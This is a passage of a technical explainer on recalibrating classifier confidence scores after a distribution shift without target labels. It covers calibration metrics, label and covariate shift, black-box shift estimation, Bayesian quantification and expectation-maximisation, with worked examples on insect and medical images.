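# Recalibrating AI confidence scores after a distribution shift, without labels

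## Calibration, distribution shift and the missing labels

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as chest X-rays into pneumonia and no pneumonia. It usually also outputs a probability for each class, called a confidence score. The classifier is calibrated if these scores match how often each class occurs, so that 80% of the X-rays given an 80% score for pneumonia do show pneumonia. Calibration matters most where nobody can check the answers one by one. For example, a hospital might send every scan scored above 10% for pneumonia to a radiologist. Choosing that cut-off relies on about one in ten scans with a 10% score showing pneumonia.

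Developers check calibration on source data, the labelled examples on which they trained or tested the model. After deployment, the model runs on target data, which may differ because the hospital bought a new scanner, the patients come from a different town, or the season changed. Such a difference between the two populations is called a distribution shift. Checking calibration again requires labels for the target data. Developers often build a classifier because labelling is slow and expensive, so they usually don't have these labels.

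Unlabelled target data alone provide no information about calibration. Combined with an assumption about what stayed the same during the shift, they can sometimes determine it completely, but the result is only as reliable as the assumption.

### Measuring calibration

A classifier with two outputs, "high" and "low", is enough to show most of the ideas. Half the source cases are positive, and 80% of the positives and 20% of the negatives score "high". Out of 100 source cases, 40 positives and 10 negatives score "high", so "high" should carry a confidence of 80%. The other 10 positives and 40 negatives score "low", which should carry a confidence of 20%. If the model outputs these two confidences, it is perfectly calibrated on the source data.

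The most common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one groups predictions of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and observed frequency in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If the model output 90% for "high" instead of 80%, half the cases would have a gap of 10 percentage points and the other half would have none, so the ECE would be 0.05.

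ECE is easy to read, but its value depends on how cases are grouped. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, add that it is unstable on small test sets. A model that outputs 50% for every source case also has a perfect ECE of zero but is useless for any decision. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, give this as the reason calibration alone does not guarantee utility. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that act as judges, treats ECE as a secondary measure, partly for these reasons.

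The Brier score does penalise the empty forecast. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0, and lower is better. A forecast of 80% costs 0.04 if the case is positive and 0.64 if it is negative. The two-output classifier averages 0.16 on the source data, and the model that always outputs 50% gets 0.25. (Papers that add up the squared errors over all classes report twice these figures for a two-class problem.)

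Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) explain in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that the Brier score can be split into two parts. The calibration part is the squared gap between stated confidence and observed frequency, averaged over the groups. The refinement part measures how mixed the groups are. A group with a share f of positives contributes f × (1 − f), which is 0.16 at 80% and 0.25 at 50%. Both models above have a calibration part of zero and differ only in refinement. Changing "high" from 80% to 90% adds 0.005 to the calibration part and does not change refinement. Recalibration affects only the calibration part, because it changes the number attached to each group but does not make the model better at telling positives from negatives.

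When labels are available, the standard fix is temperature scaling. A neural network produces a raw score for each class, then converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature, before this conversion. For example, with two classes and raw scores of 4 and 0, a temperature of 2 lowers the network's confidence from 98% to 88%. The model's answer stays the same because the ranking of the classes doesn't change. Developers choose the temperature that makes the correct labels of a held-out set most probable, and this works well on data of the same kind. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, used it to cut the ECE of one image classifier, ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes.

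All of this assumes that each case has one right label. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, fitted temperatures to single labels but scored the models against the full distribution of human judgments. In all nine pairings of model and dataset, the Brier score was worse than with a temperature fitted to that distribution, by 0.002 to 0.134. The larger differences were on language tasks.

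### How calibration degrades

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of calibration methods under shift. They trained image classifiers on clean pictures and tested them on copies with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, the plain network had a median ECE of 0.127 across the distorted test sets. Temperature scaling, fitted on clean pictures, lowered this to 0.049. For the harder distortions, at the 75th percentile of ECE, it lowered the error from 0.288 to 0.180, which is still large. Averaging ten separately trained networks gave 0.110 at the same percentile. On a dataset of advertising clicks, where the shift consisted of randomly reassigned category codes, temperature scaling raised the median ECE slightly, from 0.097 to 0.113.

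More recent models also become miscalibrated under shift. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) put a simple classifier on top of each of 16 image encoders (networks that turn a picture into a list of features) and tested them on satellite and aerial images. Average ECE was between 0.03 and 0.04 on clean images. Under the heaviest artificial cloud, it ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, depending on the encoder, because average accuracy fell from 84% to 15% while confidence fell much less. The researchers fitted temperatures on 400 clean images per dataset, as a developer could realistically do before deployment. At medium cloud, this changed the ECE of the encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial imagery from 0.400 to 0.403. Picking the encoder with the best calibration on clean images did not help much either, because the encoders' calibration ranking on clean images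 was almost unrelated to their ranking under medium cloud.

These clouds were computer-generated, and the researchers did not retrain the encoders, so the exact figures may not carry over to other deployments. Large errors also occur without artificial corruption. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports ECE above 0.55 for uncorrected models moved from ImageNet photographs to sketches of the same classes.

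It is easier to predict that a model will be miscalibrated under shift than whether it will be overconfident or underconfident. Most studies find overconfidence, but Hekler and colleagues found that several newer ImageNet models are underconfident before any shift. Shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which partly cancels these models' initial error. On ImageNet-V2, a later set of test images collected by the original procedure, the newer models' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of older models rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Temperature scaling could therefore make calibration under shift worse. It raised the ECE of EVA, one of the newer models, by 0.034 under the strongest distortions. When the team fine-tuned models on images of skin lesions, they saw the usual pattern of calibration error rising with classification error.

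Some choices made before deployment can make a model more robust to shift. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as a change of scanner or of patient population. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained networks were better calibrated than models trained from scratch. For single models, mixing some unrelated pictures of textures into the calibration set also helped, though it often worsened calibration on the source data. That trade-off is hard to avoid with any correction fixed before deployment, because the right amount of correction differs from one shift to the next.

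### Label shift and covariate shift

Adapting the correction to the target data requires some idea of how they differ from the source data. Most of the literature uses one of two assumptions about this difference.

Under label shift, the class proportions differ between source and target, but the distribution of inputs within each class, called the class-conditional distribution, stays the same. For example, flu is less common in summer than in winter, but patients who have it show much the same fever and cough in both seasons. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) also requires every class to occur in the source data, since one cannot learn what a class looks like from data that doesn't include it.

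Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. For example, a model that predicts strokes from age and blood pressure might be moved to a town with more pensioners. A 75-year-old with a given blood pressure has the same risk as before, but there are more 75-year-olds. Correcting for this shift also places a condition on the source data, which must cover the kinds of input that occur in the target. Otherwise there are no source examples of those inputs to reweight.

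Flores and colleagues link the choice between the two assumptions to the direction of cause and effect. Flu causes fever, so the symptoms follow from the label, and label shift is the natural assumption. Age contributes to strokes, so the label follows from the inputs, and covariate shift is the natural assumption. The direction is not always so clear in practice, and the choice matters because the two assumptions generally cannot both hold. If flu becomes rarer but other causes of fever do not, a fever is weaker evidence of flu than before. The probability of the label given the input has then changed, which covariate shift rules out.

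### Correcting for known class proportions

Sometimes the new class proportions are known. Flores and colleagues note that developers of medical scores often train on deliberately balanced data, with a much higher proportion of sick people than a clinic would see, while the clinic may have a good estimate of its own disease rate. Under label shift, the correction is then a short calculation.

Write s for the model's output and y for the class. By Bayes' rule, the source probability of the class given the output is

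P_source(y | s) = P(s | y) × P_source(y) / P_source(s).

The term P(s | y) has no subscript because label shift makes it the same in both populations. The target version is

P_target(y | s) = P(s | y) × P_target(y) / P_target(s).

Dividing the second line by the first removes P(s | y):

P_target(y | s) = P_source(y | s) × [P_target(y) / P_source(y)] × [P_source(s) / P_target(s)].

The last bracket is the same for every class, so one can drop it, multiply each class probability by the ratio of that class's new share to its old share, and then divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. Ziegler and Czyż (2019), in *Unsupervised Recalibration*, prove this for any number of classes. Their proof assumes only that the distribution of the model's outputs within each class stays the same, which is a weaker condition than assuming the same of the inputs.

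If positives fall from 50% to 20% of cases in the two-output example, the factor is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 for the positive class and 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 for the negative class. For "high", the old probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 both become 0.32, and rescaling gives a 50% chance of a positive. For "low", 0.2 and 0.8 become 0.08 and 1.28, which gives about 6%. Counting cases directly gives the same results. Out of 100 target cases, 16 of the 20 positives and 16 of the 80 negatives score "high", so half of the "high" cases are positive. The other 4 positives are among the 68 "low" cases, or about 6%.

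The correction lowers the Brier score on the target data from 0.160 to 0.118. The miscalibration would otherwise be easy to miss, because the uncorrected score is the same as on the source data. The target cases are easier on average, which happens to offset the miscalibration. The usual version of ECE doesn't reveal the problem either, because it is based only on the class the model predicts. The model predicts "positive" for "high" and "negative" for "low", both with 80% confidence, and is right in 80 of the 100 target cases. This version of ECE is therefore zero, although the "positive" predictions are right only half the time. Grouping by the probability of the positive class instead gives an ECE of 0.19.

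The formula also requires a model that was calibrated on the source data. If the model had output 90% for "high" when the correct figure was 80%, the same steps would give 69% instead of 50%. Any miscalibration left over from development carries over into the corrected scores, so the model has to be calibrated first, with temperature scaling or a similar method.

### Why unlabelled data are not enough

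Usually nobody knows the new class proportions either, and only the deployed model's outputs are available. Suppose that 32% of the target cases score "high", down from 50% in the source data. The following three scenarios would all produce exactly this figure.

| World | What happened | Share of positives | "High" means | "Low" means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Positives became rarer; each class scores as before | 20% | 50% | 6% |
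| B | Positives are as common as before, but only 44% of them now score "high" | 50% | 69% | 41% |
| C | The mix of scores changed; the probability of the label given the score did not | 39% | 80% | 20% |

World A is the label shift just worked through. In World B the positives have become harder to recognise, perhaps because a disease now presents differently. There, 22 of the 50 positives and 10 of the 50 negatives score "high", so 69% of the high scores (22 out of 32) are positives. World C is covariate shift, treating the score as the input, and the old confidence needs no correction. A developer who assumes World A when World C is true will lower the confidence from 80%, which was correct, to 50%.

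More unlabelled data would not help. A million target cases would pin the share of "high" scores down to 32% very precisely, and all three worlds would still fit. Two numbers describe the source model's behaviour on each class, namely how often positives score "high" and how often negatives do. Call their target values a and b, and call the target share of positives p. The unlabelled data supply a single equation,

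p × a + (1 − p) × b = 0.32,

and "high" should mean p × a / 0.32. That is one equation for three unknowns. With no further restriction, "high" could mean anything from 0% to 100%. Label shift fills the gap by taking a = 0.8 and b = 0.2 from the source data, and then p = 0.2 is the only solution.

A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the observed data, together with the assumptions, determines it uniquely. The meaning of "high" is not identifiable from the unlabelled scores and the labelled source data alone, but it becomes identifiable if we also assume label shift. Even under label shift, the class proportions would not be identifiable if positives and negatives had scored "high" equally often, because the share of "high" scores would be the same for every value of p.

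Several theorems generalize this obstacle. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target data is identifiable exactly when the source distribution, the distribution of target inputs and the assumptions about the shift together determine the probability of each target label given the input. Therefore, no method of estimating accuracy without target labels can work for every kind of shift.

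The same problem affects methods that return a prediction set, a list of labels meant to contain the right one with a guaranteed frequency, instead of a single probability. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) shows that without target labels or structural assumptions, sets whose guarantee holds for every possible target distribution must be nearly uninformative in the worst case. The proof uses a target population in which every label is equally likely whatever the input, a possibility that unlabelled inputs cannot rule out. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar result for guarantees that must hold within each class, showing that sets can be both valid and reasonably small only if the probability of the label given the input is restricted.

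Even fairly specific knowledge may not provide such a restriction. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* considers someone who knows that the shift is either label shift or covariate shift, but not which. In the two-output example, that person can rule out World B but not World A or World C, so "high" could mean either 50% or 80%.

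## Insect photographs: inferring class proportions from a histogram of predictions

When only the class proportions change, a classifier's outputs change in a predictable way, so one can infer the new proportions from the outputs. Ziegler and Czyż developed this idea in *Unsupervised Recalibration* and tested it on a classifier that tells beetles from butterflies in photographs. They calibrated the classifier on a balanced set, then applied it to a collection with far fewer beetles. Their method estimates the new share of beetles from the classifier's outputs alone, then uses that estimate in the correction formula for known class proportions.

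Like the formula, the estimate requires each class to keep the same distribution of outputs, an assumption that Ziegler and Czyż call consistency. The photographs can change without violating it, for example if photographers start taking pictures of insects on gravel instead of grass and the classifier ignores backgrounds. But the assumption fails if a new camera blurs the pictures and beetles get lower scores as a result.

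### Why averaging the predictions is not enough

Averaging the model's confidence over the target data is the obvious way to estimate the share of positives, but it can overestimate that share. In the two-output example, where the share of positives fell from 50% to 20%, 32% of the target cases score "high" (80%) and 68% score "low" (20%). The average is 0.32 × 0.8 + 0.68 × 0.2, or about 39%, almost twice the true share.

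Ziegler and Czyż prove that the average always errs in this direction for a binary classifier. Write m₁ for the average score of the positives and m₀ for the average score of the negatives. Consistency keeps both the same in the source and target data. In a population with a share p of positives, the overall average is p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀. If the share changes from p to p′, the average therefore changes by

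(p′ − p) × (m₁ − m₀).

For a classifier calibrated on the source data, the average starts out equal to p. The gap m₁ − m₀ is 1 only if every positive scores 100% and every negative scores 0%. Otherwise it is smaller, so when p changes, the average moves in the same direction as p, but by less. In the example, positives average 0.68 and negatives 0.32, a gap of 0.36, so a fall of 30 percentage points in the share of positives lowers the average by only about 11 points.

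This happens because a calibrated score already reflects the class proportions in the source data. When the evidence in a picture is weak, the score stays close to the source share of positives, which is out of date. Counting the pictures that score "high" also gives an estimate that is too low, 32%.

### The matrix equation

The size of the shortfall can be computed from the source data, so one can undo it. Ziegler and Czyż divide the range of scores into bins and use labelled source cases to find how often each class falls into each bin. These frequencies form a matrix M, with one row per bin and one column per class. The target data supply a histogram h, the share of cases in each bin. Under consistency, the histogram is a weighted sum of the columns, and the weights are the target class proportions p:

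M × p = h.

In the two-output example, the row for "high" is the equation from the previous section, 0.8 × p + 0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.32, where p is the share of positives alone. Its solution is p = 0.2. The row for "low" follows from the row for "high", because the shares in each histogram add up to 1.

The equation has a single solution if M has full column rank, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others. With two classes, this only requires their histograms to differ. With three or more, the condition can fail even when all the histograms differ. For example, class A might put 80% of its cases in the first bin and 20% in the second, class B 20% in the second and 80% in the third, and class C 40%, 20% and 40% in the three bins. A target population made up entirely of C then produces the same histogram as an even mix of A and B, and more unlabelled data would not distinguish the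 two. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) states the same condition for inputs of any kind, requiring the class-conditional distributions to be linearly independent.

A matrix can also meet the condition but come close to failing it. Write a and b, as before, for the shares of positives and negatives that score "high", and h for the share of all target cases that do. The solution for two classes and two bins is

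p = (h − b) / (a − b).

Dividing by a − b also magnifies the random error in h. With 1,000 target cases, h has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of about 1.5 percentage points. For the 80/20 classifier, dividing by 0.6 turns this into 2.5 points in the estimated share of positives. For a classifier that gives "high" to 55% of positives and 45% of negatives, dividing by 0.1 turns a similar error into 16 points. This weaker classifier would give a negative estimate in about one sample in ten, and it would need about 41,000 target cases to match the 80/20 classifier's precision.

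These figures don't include error in the matrix, which developers have to estimate from labelled cases. With 100 labelled cases per class, error in the 80/20 matrix alone contributes a standard error of about 5.5 points, more than twice that from the 1,000 unlabelled cases. Collecting more unlabelled data doesn't reduce this part of the error.

### Adjusted count and black-box shift estimation

The formula for p is called the adjusted count because it adjusts the plain count h for the classifier's errors. Buck and Gart used it in epidemiology in 1966, and Forman returned to it in 2008. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) arrived at the same estimator for any number of classes and called it black-box shift estimation. They acknowledge learning of the earlier work only after submitting their paper.

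"Black-box" means the method needs only the classifier's outputs. The classifier can be biased or badly calibrated as long as its matrix is invertible. Lipton and colleagues fill the matrix with joint frequencies, such as the share of all source cases that are both positive and scored "high". Solving the equation gives the ratio of new share to old share for each class, which the correction formula uses.

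Lipton and colleagues also prove a bound on the squared error of these ratios. The bound shrinks as the labelled and unlabelled samples grow, and is inversely proportional to the square of the matrix's smallest singular value, which measures how far the matrix is from losing full rank. With balanced source data, this value is 0.3 for the 80/20 classifier and 0.05 for the 55/45 one, so the bound is 36 times as large for the weaker classifier. The singular value depends only on source data, so developers can estimate it before deployment, and Lipton and colleagues suggest using it to choose between classifiers. If the matrix is still degenerate, they recommend using the model's probabilities instead of its hard decisions, or merging the classes the model cannot tell apart.

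Their method includes a test for whether to correct the classifier. Under label shift with an invertible confusion matrix, the class proportions have changed if and only if the histogram of predictions has. A developer can therefore compare the source and target histograms first, and correct the classifier only if they differ by more than chance would explain. Without this check, noise in the estimated ratios could worsen a classifier that needed no correction.

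### A likelihood and a prior

Solving the equation directly can give impossible answers such as negative shares, and it treats a histogram of 20 cases like one of 20,000. Ziegler and Czyż instead look for the class proportions that make the observed counts most probable. If n target cases fall into the bins with counts k₁, k₂ and so on, the multinomial distribution gives the probability of these counts as

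n! / (k₁! × k₂! × …) × (M × p)₁^k₁ × (M × p)₂^k₂ × …

where (M × p)₁ is the share of cases that proportions p would put in the first bin. The method searches only among valid proportions, so it cannot return a negative share. It also allows more bins than classes, which keeps more of the information in the scores. In their main application, Ziegler and Czyż had good experience with four bins for two classes.

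To steady the estimate on small samples, Ziegler and Czyż add a penalty, R(p), for moving away from the source proportions. The method minimises the negative log-likelihood plus R(p), which is the same as maximising the likelihood multiplied by exp(−R(p)). In Bayesian terms, exp(−R(p)) acts as a prior, which describes how plausible each set of proportions was before any target data arrived. The result is the most probable set of proportions given the prior and the data. They chose a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, reasoning that a new population probably resembles the old one unless there is evidence that it differs.

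The table shows the effect in the two-output example. The penalty has the same weight as ten labelled target cases, five positive and five negative. In every row with data, exactly 32% of the cases score "high".

| Target cases | Estimated share of positives | "High" means | "Low" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 25 | 36% | 69% | 12% |
| 100 | 27% | 60% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 21% | 52% | 6% |

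With 25 cases, the estimate without a penalty would be 20%, which happens to be correct, but its standard error would be about 16 percentage points. The penalty reduces this random error but biases the estimate towards the old proportions. As cases accumulate, the likelihood outweighs the penalty. Ziegler and Czyż prove that the estimate converges to the true proportions if the matrix has full rank and the prior does not rule those proportions out.

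### Intervals for proportions and for scores

A single estimate doesn't show how much of it comes from the data and how much from the prior. *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (Ziegler and Czyż, 2024) therefore computes the whole posterior distribution, which gives the plausibility of every set of class proportions given the data. It treats the matrix as unknown too, so the result reflects the limited number of labelled cases. The model's only inputs are the counts of labelled cases in each combination of class and bin, and of unlabelled cases in each bin. A sampling algorithm then draws many pairs of matrix and class proportions, drawing more plausible pairs more often.

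They tested this on a simulated classifier that recognised class 1 well but could barely distinguish class 2 from class 3. With 1,000 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled cases, the posterior gave a precise estimate of the share of class 1 but left wide uncertainty about how the rest divided between the other two. The researchers also solved the matrix equation on resampled copies of the data, a common way to measure uncertainty. All three versions of this approach gave unreliable estimates of every share, and two often returned negative shares. The estimates became stable only with about 10,000 cases in each sample.

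In 200 repetitions of another simulation, the posterior intervals from binned scores contained the true value at the stated rate. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) also reports that the method gives narrower intervals than resampling.

Even on an easy problem, the choice of estimator can matter when samples are small. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Ziegler and Czyż (2023) report a test on breast tumour data with 100 labelled and 150 unlabelled cases. The true share of malignant tumours was 30%. Counting the classifier's predictions gave 34%, while expectation-maximisation, the subject of the next section, gave 28%. Ziegler and Czyż argue that someone planning drug purchases should use an interval that fits their tolerance for risk rather than trust either estimate.

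One can turn intervals for the class proportions into intervals for individual confidence scores. Ziegler and Czyż point out that one could estimate the ratio of new to old shares directly for this purpose, but they do not pursue the idea. With two classes and a known matrix, one can simply put the two ends of the interval through the correction formula, because the corrected score rises steadily with the share of positives. In the running example, 1,000 target cases give a 95% interval of about 15% to 25% for the share of positives. "High" then means between 42% and 57%, and "low" means between 4% and 8%. For the 55/45 classifier, the interval for "high" is almost uninformative, running from 0% to 56%.

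If the matrix is uncertain too, one should compute the corrected score for each sampled pair of matrix and proportions, then take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. With 100 labelled cases per class, the standard error of the corrected "high" score rises from about 4 points to about 14, mostly because of uncertainty about how often negatives score "high". The interval for "low" widens to between roughly 1% and just over 10%, so a hospital that refers every case above 10% could no longer be quite sure that these cases fall below its cut-off.

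Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, get intervals without a prior. They place a confidence interval around every entry of the matrix and every bar of the target histogram. They then keep every set of ratios of new to old shares that solves the equation for some values within these intervals. If label shift holds exactly, the resulting region contains the true ratios with a guaranteed probability at any sample size.

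They used these regions to build prediction sets meant to contain the right label 90% of the time. Sets based on a single estimate of the ratios fell short of 90% when the source and target samples had only 100 cases each. These sets also fell short on a collection of news articles under the most extreme shifts. Sets that allowed for every ratio in the region stayed above 90%.

### When the scores within a class change

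None of these intervals allows for a failure of consistency. Suppose negatives in the target data score "high" 25% of the time instead of 20%. The share of "high" scores becomes 36%, and the matrix equation gives a share of positives of 27% instead of the true 20%. More data would narrow the interval but leave it centered near 27%.

Ziegler and Czyż simulated this problem with five classes and a classifier that was right 85% of the time on each class in the source data. Errors in the estimated proportions stayed moderate when target accuracy was within 5 points of 85%, and grew with larger differences. Li and colleagues met the problem in real data when they moved a classifier of driving scenes from Singapore to Boston. Even with the true ratios, prediction sets had less than 90% coverage, a sign that more than the class proportions had changed. Their wider sets still reached 90%, but the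 researchers caution that the extra width, which shrinks as samples grow, was partly making up for these other changes.

Using a classifier's hard labels (its top class for each item) instead of its probabilities may help when label shift holds only approximately. Ziegler and Czyż estimated the mix of seven cell types in a brain tumour sample, using a classifier trained on other patients' samples. Measurements of the same cell type visibly differed between samples, so strict label shift did not hold. The two methods that used the classifier's probabilities did worst, and the researchers suspect this is because hard labels vary less between samples. Their posterior averages, based on hard labels, were close to the true proportions, but so was a plain count of the predictions, because the classifier was good. Inverting the matrix directly failed until they merged the two rarest cell types.

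### Results on beetles and butterflies

The insect experiment in *Unsupervised Recalibration* used 57,742 photographs, each reduced to six sizes between 30 and 200 pixels on the longer side. The classifier was Wolfram's ImageIdentify, a general-purpose program. Ziegler and Czyż kept only its scores for beetles and butterflies, rescaled them to add up to 1, and calibrated these scores on balanced data. They then used four bins to estimate the matrix from 200 labelled full-resolution images, half beetles and half butterflies. Finally, they ran the method on the reduced versions of the remaining photographs.

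Beetles made up 11% of the collection. Averaging the uncorrected scores gave an estimate between 23% and 27%, depending on image size. The method's estimate was much closer, at 17% or less, but could still be too high by about half. Part of this error probably arose because the matrix describes scores on sharp pictures, and a classifier makes different errors on small, blurry ones. Consistency therefore did not strictly hold.

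The corrected scores were better at every size. The figures below are averages over 100 random choices of the labelled images.

| Image size | Brier score | Calibration part | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 pixels | 0.126 → 0.091 | 0.044 → 0.008 | 82.6% → 89.3% |
| 50 pixels | 0.111 → 0.078 | 0.037 → 0.004 | 84.7% → 90.2% |
| 100 pixels | 0.095 → 0.064 | 0.032 → 0.002 | 86.9% → 91.6% |
| 200 pixels | 0.087 → 0.055 | 0.032 → 0.001 | 87.9% → 92.6% |

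Almost all of the improvement in the Brier score comes from its calibration component. At 200 pixels, the refinement component is about 0.055 both before and after the correction. Accuracy improves because the correction moves some uncertain pictures across the 50% threshold, from beetle to butterfly. Using 2, 3, 8 or 16 bins instead of four made little difference.

When 11% of the pictures show beetles, always answering "butterfly" is right 89% of the time. The uncorrected classifier was less accurate than that even at 200 pixels, and the corrected one was barely more accurate at 30. A constant forecast of 11% would have a Brier score of 0.098, so by that measure too the corrected scores are only slightly better at 30 pixels but clearly better at 200. The correction removed the harm done by outdated proportions, but it could not supply information missing from the small pictures.

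The correction also has a drawback for anyone looking for beetles. At 30 pixels, the corrected program answers "beetle" much less often, although the share of those answers that were right rose from 32% to 63%. Ziegler and Czyż acknowledge that the method does better on common classes by doing worse on rare ones. If every class matters equally, they suggest still using the estimated proportions, but to choose a different cut-off.

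Ziegler and Czyż also compared the method with the adjusted count on artificial data. The two performed about equally well when the training data were balanced and 5% of the target cases were positive. When 5% of the training cases and half the target cases were positive, the adjusted count became unreliable, while the new method converged to the right answer. A likely reason is that a classifier trained on so few positives hardly ever predicts one, which makes the two columns of its hard-decision matrix almost identical. Ziegler and Czyż instead split the scores at their median, so both bins contained many cases.

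### Correcting each subpopulation separately

Target data often come in groups, such as photographs from different places or seasons. Ziegler and Czyż propose estimating the class proportions in each group and using them to correct that group's scores. The penalty makes this safer for small groups because it keeps each estimate near the source proportions until the group has enough cases.

Take the 80/20 classifier and two equally large sites, a forest where 80% of cases are positive and a meadow where 20% are. Half of all cases are positive, as in the source data, so a single overall correction changes nothing. Correcting by site changes a great deal:

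| Output | Without site | Forest | Meadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| "High" | 80% | 94% | 50% |
| "Low" | 20% | 50% | 6% |

The Brier score falls from 0.160 to 0.118. The calibration part was already zero, so the whole gain comes from refinement, which an overall correction cannot change. Knowing the site separates the cases that shared a score of 80% into a group where nearly all are positive and a group where half are. The site works like an extra input, but nobody has to retrain the classifier or label cases from either site.

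Ziegler and Czyż tested this on a balanced set of 12,894 insect photographs, which they divided at random into two groups with chosen shares of beetles. Correcting by group never hurt in this test, and it helped most when the groups differed most. However, random assignment guaranteed that a beetle's score did not depend on its group.

Real groups may not behave this way, and Ziegler and Czyż warn against the method if the classifier is already biased with respect to the groups. Suppose the true share of positives is 80% in the forest and 20% in the meadow, and the classifier leans towards "high" when the background is forest. It gives "high" to 90% of positives and 40% of negatives in the forest, and to 60% and 10% in the meadow. In a matrix estimated from both sites together, these rates are 84% and 16%. Solving the equation for each site then gives 94% positives in the forest and 6% in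 the meadow, because the method counts the difference between the sites twice. In the meadow, 60% of the photographs scored "high" are actually positive. The estimate of that figure was 84% before the correction and is 25% after it, so the correction makes the error larger.

They also advise against it where people want scores that don't depend on group membership. Their example is a university that recalibrates its admissions test by parental income. If richer applicants succeed more often on average, the method would give a richer applicant a higher score than a poorer one with the same test result. Better data would not remove this objection, because scores that are perfectly calibrated within each income group could still differ between the two applicants.

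## Retinal and object images: estimating class proportions by expectation-maximisation

The matrix equation works with counts, so scores of 51% and 74% have the same effect if they fall in the same bin. Expectation-maximisation (EM) uses the exact scores. EM is a general algorithm for data with hidden labels, and Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) adapted it to label shift in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. EM can also estimate how scores are distributed within each class, which is a harder problem, but here the source data provide those distributions and only the class proportions are unknown.

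### Correct, average, repeat

The procedure starts from the source proportions. Each round then has two steps:

1. Correct every target prediction with the formula for known class proportions, using the current estimate as the new proportions.
2. Average the corrected predictions. The average becomes the next estimate.

The algorithm repeats these rounds until the estimate stops changing, then outputs the last set of corrected predictions. In the two-output example, where 32% of target cases score "high", the rounds go as follows.

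| Round | Assumed share of positives | "High" means | "Low" means | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 20% | 39.2% |
| 2 | 39.2% | 72% | 14% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 32.5% | 66% | 11% | 28.4% |
| 4 | 28.4% | 61% | 9% | 25.7% |
| 10 | 21.1% | 52% | 6% | 20.8% |
| Limit | 20% | 50% | 6% | 20% |

The first round assumes the source share, so it leaves the predictions unchanged and returns their naive average, 39%. Correcting the scores with 39% removes part of the old proportions' influence, so the next average is lower. The procedure repeats until the assumed share is 20%, where the corrected scores also average 20%, and then stops.

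When the estimate is close to the answer, each round of EM removes about a quarter of the remaining error. With the weaker 55/45 classifier, each round would remove less than 1%, so EM would need hundreds of rounds. Saerens and colleagues needed at most five rounds in their first experiment, which used a neural network that was correct about 87% of the time on balanced data.

### The likelihood and its single peak

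Each round raises the likelihood, the probability of the observed target data under the estimated proportions. If class i has a target share qᵢ, the probability of seeing an input x is the sum of P(x | i) × qᵢ over the classes. Nobody knows P(x | i) for something as complicated as an image, but Bayes' rule replaces it with P_source(i | x) × P_source(x) / P_source(i). The factor P_source(x) does not depend on the proportions, so the logarithm of the likelihood is

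constant + Σₓ log( Σᵢ qᵢ × P_source(i | x) / P_source(i) ),

where the outer sum runs over the target cases. Apart from the unknown proportions, this needs only the classifier's outputs and the source proportions. In the two-output example, with q for the share of positives, the average per case is 0.32 × log(0.4 + 1.2q) + 0.68 × log(1.6 − 1.2q), plus the constant. It is largest at q = 0.2.

*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2020) proves that EM cannot get stuck at a local maximum lower than the highest one, which Saerens and colleagues had warned might happen. The log-likelihood is a sum of logarithms of linear functions of the class proportions. Each logarithm is concave, meaning that it never curves upwards, so their sum is concave too, and a concave function has no separate lower peaks. The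 paper also proves that the likelihood has an upper bound if every class occurs in the source data, and that EM converges to the maximum. Other standard optimisers would reach it as well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) reports that gradient ascent gave similar results but converged more slowly.

Saerens and colleagues also use the likelihood to test whether the class proportions have changed. Their test statistic is twice the difference between the log-likelihoods at the estimated and the source proportions. If the proportions have not changed, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than there are classes. With 100 target cases in the two-output example, it is about 13, far above the 5% cut-off of 3.84. Saerens and colleagues recommend correcting the classifier only when the test is significant, because unnecessary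 correction slightly lowered accuracy in their experiments.

### When the maximum is unique

A concave function can reach its maximum at more than one point. For the model that outputs 50% for every case, the corrected predictions equal whatever class share one assumes, so every share has the same likelihood. EM then stops at its starting value of 50%, and the output looks the same as successful convergence.

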